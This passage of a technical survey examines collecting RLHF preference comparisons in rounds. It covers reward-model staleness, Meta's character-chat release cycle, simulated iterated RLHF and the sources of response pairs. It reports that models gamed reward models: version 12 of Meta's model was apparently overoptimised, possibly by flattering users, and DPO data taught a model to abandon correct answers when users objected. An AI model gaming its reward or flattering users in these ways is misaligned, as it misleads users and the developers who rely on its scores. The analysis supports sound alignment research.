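In the notation introduced earlier, the distribution of pairs in round t is μₜ(a, b | x) = π¹ₜ(a | x) π²ₜ(b | x). The main policy, π¹ₜ, is the best one that the developers can train on the data so far. The second policy, π²ₜ, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, only has to produce responses that make the comparison informative. It can be a worse assistant than the main policy because nobody intends to release it.

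If D₀ is already diverse, the enhancer can be a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. New comparisons still help, because the main policies should come to resemble the best policy more closely than the old data did. Without a diverse D₀, the enhancer should differ from the main policy in ways that the reward model is uncertain about. Xiong and colleagues limit this difference by requiring the uncertainty the enhancer explores to be at least β times its KL divergence from the main policy.

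They measure uncertainty for a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response. The uncertainty is high for a feature if few of the compared pairs have differed in it. Suppose that citing sources, the earlier example, is unrelated to the other features. After 200 pairs that differ in it, the uncertainty about its weight is proportional to 1/√200, or about 0.07. After 4,200 such pairs, it is proportional to 1/√4,200, or about 0.015. Pairing the main policy with an enhancer that cites sources when the main policy does not would produce these pairs much faster than sampling both responses from the main policy.

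Xiong and colleagues prove that the scheme finds a nearly optimal policy under these assumptions if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of rounds it needs grows slightly faster than the number of features, d. To halve the permitted error, developers need four times as many comparisons per round but no more rounds. The guarantee applies to the main policy from at least one round, not necessarily the last, so the scheme ends by using a validation set to choose the best main policy from all the rounds.

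The theorem supports collecting comparisons in rounds, but developers can't use it to decide how many rounds to run. A reward model built on a large network has no short list of known features, and the theory assumes there is none of the misspecification that makes old comparisons misleading. A large network's uncertainty also can't be computed exactly, so developers use substitutes for the ideal enhancer. Xiong and colleagues interpret Anthropic's use of several checkpoints, and Llama 2's use of varied models and temperatures, as such substitutes.

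They also draw attention to the KL penalty, which has a different effect over several rounds than in one. The policy that maximises the penalised reward defined earlier is proportional to

π_ref(a | x) exp(r(a)/β)

If developers reset π_ref to the latest policy after every round, these exponential factors multiply. After T rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(a | x) exp((r₁(a) + … + r_T(a))/β), where π₀ is the starting model and r₁ to r_T are the successive reward models. If the rewards barely change, five rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.02. The policy can end up far from the starting model even if each round changes it only a little. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance from the starting model in every round.

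### Vendor schedules and stale data

In the formal scheme, labels arrive whenever a new policy is ready. In practice, most developers buy them from companies that have to schedule their own workers. Lambert reports that buyers must book annotators weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming. If a team then realises that its next model would be a better source of responses, it can't always postpone the work.

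He says a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, lasts six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and the vendor refine the instructions in the first weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the early batches because of poor quality. The aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

That leaves little time for feedback from one round to the next. If it takes two weeks to train a reward model and a policy on each delivery, a policy trained on the first week's comparisons is ready for annotators at the start of the fourth week, and one trained on the third week's comparisons is ready at the start of the sixth. Comparisons collected from the fourth week onwards are still useful for training, but the buyer would need a new contract to collect comparisons from the resulting policy.

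Delays in the buyer's own software make this worse. Lambert warns that comparisons that don't fit easily into an existing training pipeline often become stale before anyone uses them. A team new to the process may reach the final weeks without a better policy and have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model.

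### Rounds in a released product

Developers disclose little about the rounds of comparisons they collected for their current assistants. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he also knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and how they collected it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) details a recent cycle at Meta, covering 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested seven versions internally before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025, roughly one a month. It aimed to increase how many people chatted and how much, a different goal from making an assistant helpful.

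After the launch, users' conversations became a source of prompts. Software first removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks, then thinned out near-duplicates. It limited any one character to 3% of the sample and reserved at least 10% for prompts from the start of a conversation. Trained annotators compared alternative responses to these prompts, and the team filtered the pairs on differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour length or emojis.

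The team trained reward models on the accumulated comparisons and used them to train the next chat model. It then compared the new model with the current one in a seven-day trial, typically giving each to 10% of users. As in Anthropic's work, reinforcement learning optimized only the last response in each conversation and left the earlier turns fixed. Nie and colleagues found it important to use recent conversations, so that the earlier turns resembled what the new model would produce.

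Seven of the eight released versions increased both measures of use. The exception, version 12, shows how a policy can overoptimise within a single round despite the regular supply of new data. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the trial, the number of people chatting barely changed and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%.

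Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat an unusually high win rate, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. They aim for a win rate of about 60% in each round and keep it below 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and increased use again. The exact threshold is a rule of thumb based on only one clear failure, and it may not suit a different reward model or product.

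## How much accuracy fresh comparisons restore

Developers can measure how much fresh comparisons help by testing an old reward model and a retrained one on the same new comparisons. Nie and colleagues did this with human labels for Meta's character-playing chat model.

### Accuracy by batch at Meta

The team trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons collected up to its date. It then tested every model on held-out comparisons from all four batches. The figures below cover comparisons in which annotators read an existing conversation and ranked alternative responses to its last message. Guessing would score 50%.

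| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model had an accuracy of 72.5% on its own batch but only 56% to 58% on the next three. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on older batches never fell by more than one point from one model to the next.

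Little of this gain comes from having more data. Adding three more batches raised accuracy on the September batch by only 1.7 points, so most of the gain on a new batch must come from training on comparisons that resemble it.

Annotators also chatted with the characters and judged the responses at each turn. On this live-chat data, the reward models were 50% to 55% accurate on batches they had not trained on, little better than guessing. Retraining raised accuracy on the newest batch to between 63% and 67%.

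The September model's accuracy dropped at once on later comparisons but then stayed level, and was about the same after three months as after one. This suggests that each later batch differed from the September one in its own way, since accuracy should have kept falling if the chat model's responses had steadily become less like the training data. Nie and colleagues likewise think that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Still, some learning carried over between batches. A reward model scored 61.9% on the December batch with the November batch in its training data, compared with 55.5% without it.

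Along with the chat model, the prompts and the questions annotators were asked also changed between batches. Many prompts came from users' conversations, which changed with the product, and Meta was adding features such as image generation around this time. Although the questions changed, Meta kept its guidelines largely consistent and credits this for the compatibility of old and new data.

Meta sampled some responses from a pool of models and produced others with rewriting prompts designed by experts, so they did not all come from the newest chat model either. The table therefore shows how much comparisons from the same batch help, which may differ from how much comparisons from the current policy help. If Meta split each batch at random, the test comparisons also shared characters, topics and annotators with the training comparisons, which would favour the retrained models.

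Noise in the labels also affects these figures, and it can hide most of an improvement in accuracy. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested against one annotator's label chosen at random, training a reward model on similar labels raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%.

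The same effect could make the drop between batches look smaller than it is. Suppose one label in five is wrong at random. A reward model that is right 88% of the time would then score 73%, and one that is right 62% of the time would score 57%, so a true gap of 26 points would appear as about 16.

### Changed prompts and changed responses

Meta's table can't separate the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) varied each separately. They tested an openly available reward model on human comparisons of English summaries, then used translation software to put the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German.

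| Translated text | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% |
| Responses only | 65.7% |
| Prompts and responses | 64.4% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Translation is a crude imitation of what happens when a policy trains, since a better policy still writes in English. It may also have blurred the differences the original judges noticed, so some labels no longer fit.

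LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in responses to create shifts of different sizes. Under moderate shifts, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the shifts were severe. A policy that changes gradually would presumably produce the moderate shifts that make the reward model overconfident before it produces severe ones.

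One proposed score for detecting unfamiliar pairs without labels is −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), which is high when both responses have low rewards. It detected translated responses better than chance. But it seems poorly suited to detecting overoptimisation, because a policy that exploits a reward model produces responses with high rewards, which would be classed as familiar.

Prompts also matter when developers train the policy. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two chat models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a trial with users, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much people chatted and 1.6% higher on a measure of how many people chatted.

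Nie and colleagues present this as a comparison of on-policy and off-policy training, although both models generated their own responses during training. The experiment also did not vary which responses annotators had compared, so it doesn't show whether the reward model needed newer comparisons. It does support using recent prompts for reinforcement learning.

A reward model trained on other developers' data can also do badly on a new model's responses. Touvron and colleagues tested an Open Assistant reward model that picked the preferred response in 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. On Meta's comparisons of Llama 2 responses, its accuracy was 53.8%, while Meta's own helpfulness reward model reached 63.2%. Meta's model was much larger and was trained on labels made under the same guidelines as the test labels, so the unfamiliar responses may explain only part of the difference.

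Touvron and colleagues also found that accuracy generally improved as they added each week's comparisons, and it had not levelled off by the end of the project. Every addition made the dataset both larger and more recent, so this result doesn't show how much recency contributed.

Some reward models can score new responses accurately without new labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge separated the policy's correct and incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time. The tasks had an answer key, so the standard for a good answer could not vary between batches, as it could in Meta's chat preference data.

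### Errors within a round

Fresh comparisons can't supply labels for the new kinds of response that the next policy will learn to produce. This probably happened with version 12 of Meta's chat model, which got unusually high scores from the reward model while people chatted less.

It is unclear why version 12 failed, though. Versions 11 and 12 both used far more emojis, and Meta later changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce them. But emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 was one of the most successful releases and increased how much people chatted by 18.2%.

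Meta had also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would give a response a thumbs up. Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure as a reason to stop optimising these predictions directly with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the predictions had contributed to version 12's reward. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A policy could have raised its reward by flattering people, and fresh comparisons from annotators would not have corrected the users' reactions.

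Unwanted habits can grow even when they do not raise the reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was imitating and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Fixing this meant changing the prompts, since the emojis had no effect on the reward model's scores.

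### Anthropic's equal-sized datasets

Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained with the online comparisons to earlier ones trained without them. But the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test.

One experiment compared two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only base comparisons, in which an early model had written the responses. The second used an even split of base, best-of-N and online comparisons, about 15,000 of each. A policy was then trained against each reward model, using the same settings and only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers compared checkpoints from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

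The result can't be due to dataset size or training settings. It is evidence from human judges that replacing some early comparisons with newer ones can produce a better policy. But half of the newer comparisons came from best-of-N sampling with the original kind of model, so the online comparisons may not explain all of the improvement. A third policy, trained on only base and best-of-N comparisons, would have helped separate their effects.

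The prompts also differed, because each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's comparisons, along with some that a language model had written. The crowdworkers may have improved by the time they labelled the newer data. Bai and colleagues compared only one training run per dataset, and they judged the datasets by the resulting policies, not by the accuracy of the two reward models.

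Bai and colleagues report that their final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out base comparisons, 70% on best-of-N comparisons and 67% on online comparisons. A stale reward model would show a similar decline, but this one had trained on all three kinds of data, including the newest. The decline therefore suggests that the newer pairs were harder to judge, which is how Bai and colleagues interpret it.

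Two good responses tend to have similar rewards, which makes judges' choices between them harder to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model would predict only 74% of choices correctly if every pair had a reward gap of 1.05, and 67% if every gap were 0.71.

Llama 2's results also show how much accuracy depends on the difference in quality between the two responses. Touvron and colleagues report that their helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they found one response significantly better, and on 54.7% of pairs in which they found the difference negligible or were unsure.

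The online comparisons were also the smallest of Anthropic's three helpfulness groups, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. The effect was probably small, since Bai and colleagues estimated that doubling the helpfulness data adds only about one percentage point of accuracy.

Developers need to test old and retrained reward models on the same pairs to tell whether the old model is stale or the test is harder. In Meta's data, the September model scored 57.5% on the December batch, while the December model scored 74.2%. A model trained on similar pairs could evidently handle the December batch. Anthropic's three figures come from a single reward model, so they don't allow this comparison.

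### Simulated rounds

In a simulation, researchers can hold the judge and the source of prompts fixed while the responses change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of training on AlpacaFarm's chatbot requests. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million.

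In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold reward model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

One version comes close to isolating the effect of fresh comparisons because it trained each reward model only on the newest 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time. The first and fourth rounds used the same amount of data and the same starting policy, but different responses. The gold score fell below zero in the first round when the KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200, but remained positive in the fourth even at high divergences. The researchers ran this version with only four seeds.

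Wolf and colleagues also varied what carried over from one round to the next.

| What carried over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds, the newest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Keeping all of them worked best, and the sample did slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Reward models | The newest one, or several combined by averaging their scores or weights, or by taking the lowest score | Combining the small reward models gave little benefit, while the larger ones gained more from combining scores |
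| Starting policy | The original supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a point between earlier policies | Restarting from the original model was the most reliable |

Keeping every comparison gave the reward model 4,000 examples instead of 1,000 by the fourth round, so quantity probably explains part of the advantage. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy would show how much. The fixed-size sample avoids this difference in quantity, and its small lead over the newest comparisons alone suggests that old ones remain useful. Their usefulness makes sense when the policy restarts from the original model, because the reward model has to score responses like the early ones again before the policy moves away from them.

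Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but did not disappear. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed each round. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest rewards, which strongly influence policy training. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they did so fastest in the first round. For most versions, the gains levelled off after three rounds.

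New comparisons did not always help an overoptimised policy recover. When each round continued training the policy from the previous round, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this partly to its responses becoming less varied after prolonged training, which left little for reinforcement learning to improve.

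These effects may differ in size for commercial assistants. A small reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons has large errors to correct, and the very weak KL penalty let the policies move far from their starting point. Developers with stronger reward models might gain less from each round, or need more rounds before the gains level off.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind simulation study, used larger models and far more labels. It trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 comparisons. A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, judged each comparison.

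In the offline version, the starting model wrote every response. In the periodic version, the researchers trained a new reward model and policy on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons. The new policy then wrote the next set of responses. They shuffled the prompts, so the mix of topics stayed the same throughout. The periodic version achieved a much higher win rate against the starting model with the same number of comparisons.

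This is good evidence that newer responses can improve the policy, at least with a simulated judge. Asghari and colleagues also used that judge to select the best checkpoint from each offline or periodic training run. This would have protected the offline policy from the worst effects of training too long, but the periodic version still did better. Because they measured win rates, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from a more accurate reward model.

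Another version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. It also changed the training rule and how it selected responses for policy updates, so the effect of fresh comparisons is harder to isolate. The paper's best-known result comes from a different version, which needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline policy's performance at 200,000. That version also asked the judge about the pairs on which its reward estimates disagreed most, so fresh responses alone don't explain the tenfold reduction.

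Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining on reweighted old comparisons can help even without new labels. A fair test of fresh comparisons should therefore include a reward model retrained on old data, and give both policies the same KL penalty and number of training steps.

### On-policy reward models in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that reward models work better when they are on-policy. However, it uses the term to describe how well a reward model's base model and training prompts match those of the policy, not whether the comparisons contain the policy's latest responses.

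RewardBench 2 tests reward models, mostly by having them pick the one correct response out of four. To find out whether a high score predicts success in training, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge and skills.

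Reasonably good reward models that matched the policy raised this average to about 60, similar to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. Reward models built on a different version of the base model did much worse, even when they had some of the highest benchmark scores. One such version was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which started from the same original model as Tulu 3 but had different later training. The gap remained when the strength of the KL penalty changed.

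A mismatch in training data also reduced performance, though less than a mismatch in the base model. Reward models trained only on Skywork, a public collection, did worse when PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, but the two collections also differ in their responses and labels. The researchers did not replace older responses with newer ones while keeping the prompts and base model constant, so the experiment can't show what fresh comparisons contribute.

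The largest effect in these experiments came from the model used to build the reward model, a problem that can persist even if a developer collects fresh comparisons every week. The poor results of "off-policy" reward models therefore don't show that old comparisons made them inaccurate, although a reader who assumes the usual definition of "off-policy" could interpret them that way.

The mismatch did not cause the same problem in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on other tests. This may be because best-of-16 sampling only selects from the original model's responses, while PPO can move the policy towards responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

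Higher benchmark accuracy also stopped helping PPO beyond a certain point. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. The benchmark mostly uses other models' responses, so these scores don't measure accuracy on responses from the policy being trained. Still, a large gain on a fixed test set may not improve the policy.

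## Which models write the responses, and how they are sampled

Developers who collect new comparisons must decide whether both responses in a pair should come from the same model and how much randomness to allow in sampling them. These decisions affect which differences the judge sees and whether a reward model can predict the judge's choice just by recognising which model wrote each response.

### Two responses from one model

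*HelpSteer* (2023) describes Nvidia's first human-labelled dataset of this kind, in which a single model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. Responses from one model tend to share a tone and layout, so the judge mostly compares their content. For example, one explanation of why the sky is blue might contain an error that the other avoids. The reward model can learn fine distinctions from such pairs, and identifying which model wrote a response would not help it predict the label.

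The reward model can still learn to favour length. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.26 between annotators' ratings of verbosity and helpfulness in the original HelpSteer data. A model's longer answers may simply be more complete. But the reward model could then keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps, as in Gao and colleagues' example.

Using a single model also limits what judges can compare. If the model never asks clarifying questions, the comparisons can't show whether people would have liked them. A mistake the model always makes appears in both responses, so the labels contain no evidence against that mistake.

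### Two different models

When judges compare responses from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, the reward model can learn whether people like what training has changed. But it can also learn to reward a change that merely accompanied an improvement. Llama 2's responses grew longer during the project, for example, so a late checkpoint would probably write more than an early one. Even if judges preferred the late checkpoint for its accuracy, the reward model could learn to reward length.

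A model from another family can show judges knowledge and behaviour that the policy lacks, but its style is probably easier to recognise. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well style can predict the labels in an extreme case, where model A writes every preferred response and model B writes every rejected one. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of their responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, can identify the preferred response with an accuracy of

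1/2 + |p_A − p_B| / 2

Suppose A uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and B in 20%. In 64% of pairs, only A's response has them, and the classifier is right. In another 32%, either both responses have them or neither does, and the classifier is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, even though bullet points have nothing to do with quality. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

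The shortcut is less useful when a judge chooses the preferred response and each model wins some of the time. If judges ignore bullet points and prefer A's response in 70% of pairs, the classifier's accuracy falls to 62%. If each model wins half the time, it falls to 50%, no better than guessing. This is a reason to pair the policy with a model of similar quality.

Checking the dataset as a whole can miss a shortcut. Model A might use more bullet points than Model B when answering programming questions and fewer when writing letters. These differences could cancel out overall, yet bullet points would still predict the label within each type of prompt. Curci and colleagues point out that a model can recognise the type of prompt and exploit the pattern within it.

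### How well style predicts the label

To measure these shortcuts, Curci and colleagues took an open preference dataset built with many models and an AI judge, and replaced its responses with responses from fixed pairs of models. They labelled the larger model's response as preferred without using a judge, following a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

| Models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses | Share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer | Median difference in length (characters) |
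|---|---|---|
| Many models, with an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |

Length barely predicts the label in the OLMo 2 pair, but formatting can predict it. The researchers trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, in answers to mathematics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length. It separated preferred from rejected responses perfectly on another pair, which they chose to show how extreme the problem can become.

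Curci and colleagues then trained several models on this data with DPO. Models trained on responses from a fixed pair of models ranked their training pairs correctly far more often, but did worse on benchmarks. For OLMo 2 1B, the original dataset raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

The original dataset used both more models and a judge, so the researchers also tried using nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark performance and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Compared with fixed pairs, this improved the average result for three of the four models they trained. The gain for Gemma 2 2B, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results were still well below those from the original dataset, so using more models seems to close only part of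 the gap.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs in which one model always wrote the preferred response and another always wrote the rejected one, this time with responses scored by an AI judge. It used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs containing one of the model's own responses and one from another model. Before training, the model averaged 16.9 on three benchmarks. Training raised the average to 29.4 when either response could be preferred and to 23.4 when the model's own response was always preferred, but lowered it slightly, to 15.9, when its own response was always rejected.

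He and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns in its own writing. They suggest the worst result may also have occurred because always rejecting the model's own responses pushes it away from what it normally writes.

### Traits that the data never show

The choice of models can change behaviour that appears nowhere in the comparisons. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

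In almost half of Olmo 3's DPO data, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the other pairs used responses from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate of switching to 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Training on the pairs from the pool alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

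Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model seems to have picked up this difference. But Blank and colleagues found no example of this behaviour in the data. Among about 260,000 comparisons, only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact, and those corrections were legitimate. Removing up to 60,000 comparisons that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect.

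Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses caused less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that the model learned mainly from the contrast between the two models' responses. The result also held for another open model, Tulu 3 8B. Its original DPO data, drawn from a pool and labelled by an AI judge, slightly reduced the rate of switching, but replacing the responses with Qwen pairs more than doubled the rate. These experiments did not use human labels or a separate reward model, so the effect could be weaker in standard RLHF.

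### Drawing from a pool of models

Drawing responses from many models makes it harder to predict the label from which model wrote a response. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, and picked four at random for each of about 64,000 prompts. They included several sizes of some models, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models in the same family tend to write alike, so the same style could appear in both good and bad responses. To add variety, they also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty.

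GPT-4 then scored all four responses together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Training requires pairs of responses, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a popular way to make them. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

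This way of forming pairs partly restores the link between which model wrote a response and how the response is labelled. Suppose the 17 models had a fixed order of quality. When the ninth-best model was among the four, it would write the preferred response 10% of the time and the rejected one 30% of the time, so it would lose three-quarters of its comparisons. If developers used all six pairs for each prompt, it would win half of its comparisons. When only the top response can be the preferred one, the preferred responses come mostly from a few strong models, and the reward model may learn to favour those models' habits.

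The choice of judge can add to the problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged a pool of responses that included its own.

Nvidia's later HelpSteer datasets used human judges and included responses from more than one model. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues always took the two responses to a prompt from different sources. Three generations of Nvidia's own Nemotron models wrote 86% of the responses, an open model called Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to 0.06, from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. But Nvidia also changed the prompts and increased the number of annotators per response from one to at least three, so the variety of models may not explain the drop.

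HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models, including one with 2 billion parameters and another with 340 billion. Annotators compared responses from two different models for each of its 40,476 samples. Nvidia chose only models whose licences allow commercial use, a constraint that many public datasets share.

Human judges may pay little attention to style. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9% of the explanations of their choices, and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. However, people don't always know or report what influenced them. Even if style played no part in their choices, a reward model could still learn to score responses by style rather than quality whenever the better models shared a style.

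The models in a pool don't all have to be strong. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared subsets of UltraFeedback containing responses from only the highest-scoring, middle-scoring or lowest-scoring models, with 10,000 prompts each. It concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. But responses from weaker models may be less useful for training a larger model. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that its own data outperformed UltraFeedback by more for a 70-billion-parameter model than for an 8-billion one, and suggested that this was because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the larger one.

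### Adding the policy's own responses

A pool of other models may not make the same mistakes as the model being trained. Tulu 3 therefore added pairs with one response from the model about to undergo DPO and one from the pool. With the same prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, including these pairs gave better average results than using the pool alone.

He and colleagues compared more combinations. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the policy and four from other models, and had an AI judge score them. Pairing one of the policy's responses with each of the other models' responses worked best. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.4 points on average, and pairs from the policy alone by 2.6 points. Every version used the same number of pairs and the same distribution of score differences, so neither can explain the result.

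Pairs from the policy alone may have done worst because their two responses differ in fewer ways. The mixed pairs include the policy's own mistakes and alternatives it would rarely produce. This comparison and the Tulu 3 comparison both used DPO and AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about what a reward model learns from human choices.

### Filtering out shortcuts

Developers can also remove pairs that would teach a shortcut, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta with their filters on length and emojis. Limiting how much the two responses differ in such features is not always enough. If the preferred response is ten words longer in every pair, a filter that allows differences of up to twenty words will keep every pair, and length will still predict every label.

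A second check at Meta can catch this. The team compared how often stylistic features, including formatting, emojis and phrases such as "I feel like", appeared in preferred and rejected responses. It updated the list of features as the model changed, and looked for sudden changes in the model's style after each stage of training.

Filtering can also remove useful comparisons, because length sometimes matters, as when someone asks for a one-sentence answer and gets a page. Developers can instead collect comparisons that contradict the shortcut. Meta's reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct it and added examples to the chat model's training data. On a set of difficult prompts, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

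Test sets need the same checks, or a model may score well by using a shortcut. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) describes an example from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In its mathematics questions, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly without checking the mathematics.

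### A response written by people

Even a varied pool can lack some kinds of response if language models write everything in it. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on model-written text gave a very inaccurate score to a response written by Anthropic researchers. People can combine qualities that rarely occur together in a model's responses, such as a helpful tone and an unusual kind of error. If no comparison contains that combination, the reward model has to extrapolate how much the error matters.

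One example shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. They matter most if reinforcement learning pushes the policy to produce similar text, or if developers use the reward model to score human writing. Including some human-written responses, as HelpSteer2 does, exposes the reward model to human writing. But human writers have recognisable habits too, and if their responses nearly always won or lost, the reward model could learn to use those habits as another shortcut.

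### How temperature affects variety

Suppose a model can continue a response in three ways, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this is 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 67%.

| Temperature | First continuation | Second continuation | Third continuation | Chance that two draws coincide |
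|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| 1.3 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 56% |

At a temperature of 0.7, about 1,800 of 10,000 pairs would differ at this point, compared with about 4,400 at 1.3. The other pairs may differ later in the response, but they can't show which of the three continuations people prefer.

RLHF reduces this variety. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales. Suppose the first continuation leads to a reward 0.2 higher than the other two, and β is 0.1. Its probability rises from 80% to 97%, and two draws at a temperature of 1 are the same 94% of the time. A reward gap of 0.2 means that judges would prefer the first continuation to either of the others only 55% of the time, yet judges in the next round will rarely see the others.

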